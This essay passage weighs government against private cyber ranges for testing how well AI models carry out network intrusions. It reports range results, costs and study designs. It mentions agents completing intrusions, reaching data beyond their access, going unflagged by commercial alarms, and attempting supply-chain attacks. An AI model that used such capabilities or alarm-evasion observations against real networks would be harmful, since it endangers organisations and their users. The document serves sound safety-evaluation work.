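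Physical realism also makes it harder to repeat a test. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its newest range, Zero Energy, from 10 to 13 November 2026, a period of at most 96 hours. The fastest of the twelve runs took 5.3 hours and the median was 15.4, so together they took at least 124 hours (6 × 15.4 + 6 × 5.3). The institute must have run more than one copy of the network at once. An agency with one replica hospital would have had to do the runs one at a time and reset the equipment after each.

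### Defenders, alarms and secrecy

Skilled defenders are scarce in government too. Ghanem thinks few good ranges exist partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real systems, which he considers probably the right use of their time. A defended trial would take even more of their time. If three people watched each of Astra's twelve runs and every run lasted the median 15.4 hours, they would spend about 550 working hours on one model, or 14 weeks of one person's time. They would also learn the agent's habits as the trial went on, so the last run would be harder for the agent than the first.

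AI defenders would cost less and could start each run with no memory of the previous one. *COHORT* (2026) distinguishes several kinds. A scripted defender carries out a fixed list of actions, which makes runs easy to compare but gives the attacker a predictable opponent. A planning defender chooses its actions using a model of the network's current state. Others learn by trial and error in a simulator, but their decisions are hard to explain and they adapt poorly to a new network. Defenders built on language models can explain what they do and move between networks more easily. To make runs comparable while also testing against a realistic opponent, a tester could use a scripted defender in some runs and a language model in others.

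Groups outside government have also published work on defended networks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested their attacking agent against AI defenders on several such groups' ranges. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* says that Alias Robotics itself, the University of Naples and a company called CYBER RANGES built them. They published in April 2026, the same month UK AISI announced that it would build its own defended ranges. Zero Energy, which followed, has automated security controls but still no security team.

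A tester can buy the commercial alarms that a typical company uses. Governments may have better sensors on their most sensitive networks, but using those sensors would make a range more like a ministry's network and less like those of the hospitals and small firms that criminals usually attack.

Private companies can match government secrecy more easily than it might seem. Irregular, a private testing company, keeps its test environments private and publishes only overall results, mainly to keep the answers out of training data. Government testers take the same precaution in areas other than hacking. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST service that grades models on data the agency supplies only for that purpose.

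Even a classified range may not stay secret from the developer. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the record of a trial could end up in the next model's training data unless a contract prevents it. A government can avoid this problem by holding the weights itself or by replacing the range after use. A private evaluator could also replace its range, but is less likely to receive the weights.

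Governments' legal advantage is also smaller than the strong case suggests. Hacking laws in both the United States and the United Kingdom mainly concern access without permission, and the owner of a range can give permission, as clients already do for penetration tests. Governments may still have captured malware and unpublished attack methods that nobody else can obtain, but these matter less in a range trial because the agent is supposed to find or write its own.

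### Ranges built outside government

Zero Energy, the hardest range that UK AISI has used, is partly a private product. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The range took five months to design, build and secure. In SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI also thanks the firm for designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks. Those ranges probably include The Last Ones.

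SpecterOps sells ranges to AI developers as well as governments. Its staff break into clients' networks and reuse what worked in the ranges they build. This weakens the claim that only intelligence agencies know how real intrusions happen. But because its clients have agreed to be attacked, SpecterOps has little chance to see how a foreign intelligence service behaves on a network where it expects to stay for years.

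The company Irregular builds a different kind of test. It works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on three sets of tests. FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware instead of imitations. CyScenarioBench measures whether a model can plan an attack, adapt and recover from failures. The third set has 22 smaller challenges, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once.

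| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the experts' ratings evidently do not match how difficult the challenges are for a model. But neither model succeeded at the top level, so a private company had built targets hard enough to test the next generation of models.

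A government range was not essential for finding at least the main weakness of earlier models. In late 2025, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* described models that could write the right command but failed at long chains of steps, losing track of the network, drifting from their goal and not changing course when blocked. UK AISI's range trials in early 2026 suggested the same weakness.

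Developers can test their models on genuine products, because anyone can install an operating system or a browser. OpenAI's experts did this with GPT-6 Astra. In one test, the model took no more than 12 hours to develop a way to turn limited access to a hardened operating system into greater control, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The software in such a test is completely realistic, but the test lacks the organisation around it, with its forgotten servers, shared passwords and overworked administrators.

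Academic researchers have begun to build more realistic target networks. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) tests agents on a live network of several machines that uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and permissions. The network has security software on its machines, services that depend on one another and a complicated set of passwords. The researchers compare agents that work entirely alone, organise their own work, or follow a structure designed by experts. This comparison helps to separate what the model can do from what its operators add.

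Commercial ranges are also common, but they are mostly aimed at other customers. Cloud Range launched an "AI Validation Range" in October 2026 so that companies could check whether an AI tool stays within its limits before relying on it (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Range launches AI readiness framework for firms*). These companies want to know whether their own defensive agents are safe to use, so the range may be less suitable for finding the most a hostile agent can do.

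The private evidence has weaknesses. Irregular works for the developers whose models it measures, and outsiders can't inspect its environments. The claims from SpecterOps and Cloud Range are advertising. But a classified government range is no easier to inspect, and the agency that runs it may have its own reasons to prefer a high or low score.

### Arrangements in between

Private companies already commonly build target networks under government direction. SpecterOps describes its ranges as having "known completion paths", meaning the builders know at least one route to the goal. In Zero Energy, by contrast, nobody planted a route, so the models had to find weaknesses that the builders had left by accident, as an intruder does in a real company. The institute may have contributed most by asking for such a network, and the NCSC by checking that its defences made sense. Stein and colleagues'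 case studies show a similar division of labour, in which one body can design a test and another can judge the evidence.

The US military also buys ranges. TechIntelPro's *SimSpace Cyber Range Bridges AI Training Testing Gap for Security* (2025) names US Cyber Command among the users of SimSpace, a company that sells simulated networks. If the command's instructors practise on a commercial platform, the platform is probably realistic enough for many trials of AI models, though the command might add its own secret details.

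Under a second arrangement, governments would contribute their knowledge to ranges that others run. The Center for Data Innovation's *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) proposes joint environments in which agencies and developers test models against realistic attack scenarios. Agencies could share general patterns, as the NNSA did with its list for Anthropic. But they may be unable to release the most valuable details, such as the exact mistake that let a foreign intelligence service into a ministry.

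Defence exercises are another way to share target networks. *AEGIS* (2026) reports trials of two AI tools on the office part of the network from CIDeX 2025, a Singapore exercise for defenders of critical infrastructure. The network had 11 servers, 30 Windows desktops and five network appliances, divided into four compartments. The researchers chose it because earlier tests had mostly used single machines, flat networks or simulations.

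An exercise also brings together the people who are hardest to hire. Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026) describes a four-day exercise that the Ohio Cyber Range Institute, at the University of Cincinnati, hosted in summer 2026 with the National Guard, state agencies and private companies. If organisers let an AI agent play the attacker for part of such an exercise, testers would get a few runs against a real security team at little extra cost. Those runs would give a poor estimate of the agent's success rate, but they could show how quickly people notice it.

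Third, organisations could offer copies of their own networks. SimSpace says it builds replicas of its customers' working systems. Many companies already keep a "staging" copy of their software, where engineers test changes before releasing them to users. UK AISI used its own staging copy in a two-week exercise, which it describes in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. The copy contained no real data, but its defences and detection systems matched those of the working platform exactly.

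AISI gave agents an ordinary researcher's access and asked them to reach information that a researcher should not see. One frontier model found a five-step route that cost less than £150 in tokens and that AISI's engineers had not known about. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced system detected some of it, such as repeated attempts to assume other credentials.

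The exercise produced evidence about alarms that The Last Ones could not, and any large company with a staging copy could repeat it. Its aim was to find and repair flaws, so it was not a scored range trial. Companies might also refuse to share such a copy, because an agent that breaks into it produces instructions for breaking into the original. They would have to repair the flaws before anyone published the result, so the next model would face a different target.

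*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favors giving private testers most of the work, arguing that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. It compares this arrangement to financial auditing, in which private firms examine the accounts and public authorities set and enforce the rules. For range trials, a government could set minimum standards for targets and inspect a sample, even if private firms built and ran them all.

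### Does more realism change the verdict?

A trial can produce an estimate, such as a completion rate of 60 per cent, and a verdict, such as a decision that the model needs stronger safeguards. Greater realism nearly always changes the estimate, but it changes the verdict only if the estimate crosses the tester's threshold. Suppose a government restricts any model that completes more than half its attempts. A model that falls from 90 per cent on a public range to 60 per cent on a more realistic one is restricted either way, but a model that falls from 60 to 40 per cent is restricted only if the government relies on the public range.

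A simple range cannot show whether a model has crossed some risk thresholds. OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, if it can either devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal, or find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Success on an easy network with a planted route would not prove either ability. Zero Energy comes much closer to testing them. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs there, GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not cut short, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed none.

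UK AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already been unable to rule out that level after its own preliminary tests, before the model's release. Testing on the government range gave the judgment a firmer basis but did not overturn it.

Zero Energy and Irregular's tests both compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, so they come close to a comparison between a government range and private ones. Astra did far better on both, but the gap was much larger on AISI's Zero Energy, where Sol's completion rate was 0 per cent and Astra's was 100 per cent. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, Sol averaged 27 per cent and Astra 59 per cent. Irregular's results therefore suggest that Sol could carry out some complete attacks, which AISI's results alone would not have shown.

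The contrast may have little to do with who built the targets. Irregular's figure is an average over several scenarios, and an average tends to fall between the extremes. Zero Energy is one network, so a model may succeed every time or never, depending on whether it can get past the hardest obstacle. The tools and token budgets may also have differed. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

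OpenAI's experts also accidentally tested how a more realistic target affects the result. After GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to break into a piece of software, they discovered that the version they had tested lacked some of the protections in the finished product. The model adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. The added realism raised the estimated effort from 29 hours to 41 but did not change the verdict.

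An active defender can have a much larger effect. In tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the best defence kept the attacker from capturing any flags on two small networks. If active defence is the kind of realism that matters most, testers should pay for defenders before secret layouts or more machines.

Defenders also make failure riskier for the attacker. On an undefended network, an intruder who fails can try again. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs was about $168. At that price, a model that succeeded only 5 per cent of the time would need an average of 20 attempts and $3,360 for one success, which few organised criminals would find expensive. On a defended network, the first failed attempt may alert the security team, which can close the route before the second. A low completion rate is therefore much more reassuring on a defended network.

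More realism can also make a network easier to enter. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. This gives an agent fewer ways in, but also less to explore. A setup error gave the agent more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Testers cannot assume that a simplified range consistently overstates or understates the danger a model poses.

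The NCSC still had to use judgment to extrapolate from Zero Energy to real companies. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes its warning that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the NCSC also thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could get into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its recommended standards. A more secret range would not have helped much with this second judgment, because it concerns poorly protected companies.

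### A decisive comparison

To test the claim about governments directly, a team would run the same model on a public range and a government range, with the same tools, instructions, token budget and starting access. It would then publish the difference in completion rates. A secret agency could take part without disclosing its range's layout by running a copy of the public range in its own building and releasing only the two scores.

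Twelve runs on each range would reveal only a large effect. If the model completed all twelve on the public range, it would have to complete seven or fewer on the government range before chance became an unlikely explanation. The team would need about 97 runs on each range to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the completion rate from 60 to 40 per cent. At the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, the tokens would come to about $33,000.

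More runs would not solve a second problem, which is that any two networks differ in difficulty whoever built them. Suppose completion rates vary between ranges of the same kind with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 20 percentage points. With *k* ranges of each kind, the difference between the two averages would have a standard deviation of

√(2 × 20² / *k*) points,

even if the team measured the rate on each range perfectly. With one range of each kind, that is 28 points, so a gap of 20 points would say almost nothing about governments. With eight of each it falls to 10 points. Eight government ranges and eight public ones would cost far more than the tokens, though several agencies could each contribute one or two.

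The public ranges would also have to be new, so that the model could not have seen their solutions in training. The builders could wait until the trial ended to publish the ranges.

A cheaper experiment would start with one network and add one feature at a time, such as user traffic, then alarms, then a defender. The Department of Energy's Stormbreaker testbed already allows such comparisons. The experiment would show which features affect a model's score, and therefore which are worth paying a government to supply, though it would not test the value of secret knowledge.

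The team should test at least three or four models, because the models' ranking matters as much as the gap between their scores on public and government ranges. If every model scored 20 points lower on the government ranges but the ranking stayed the same, private testers could keep using public ranges and correct for the difference. If a model that looked harmless on the public ranges did well on the government ones, private testers using public ranges would miss a danger, and the case for government ranges would be much stronger.
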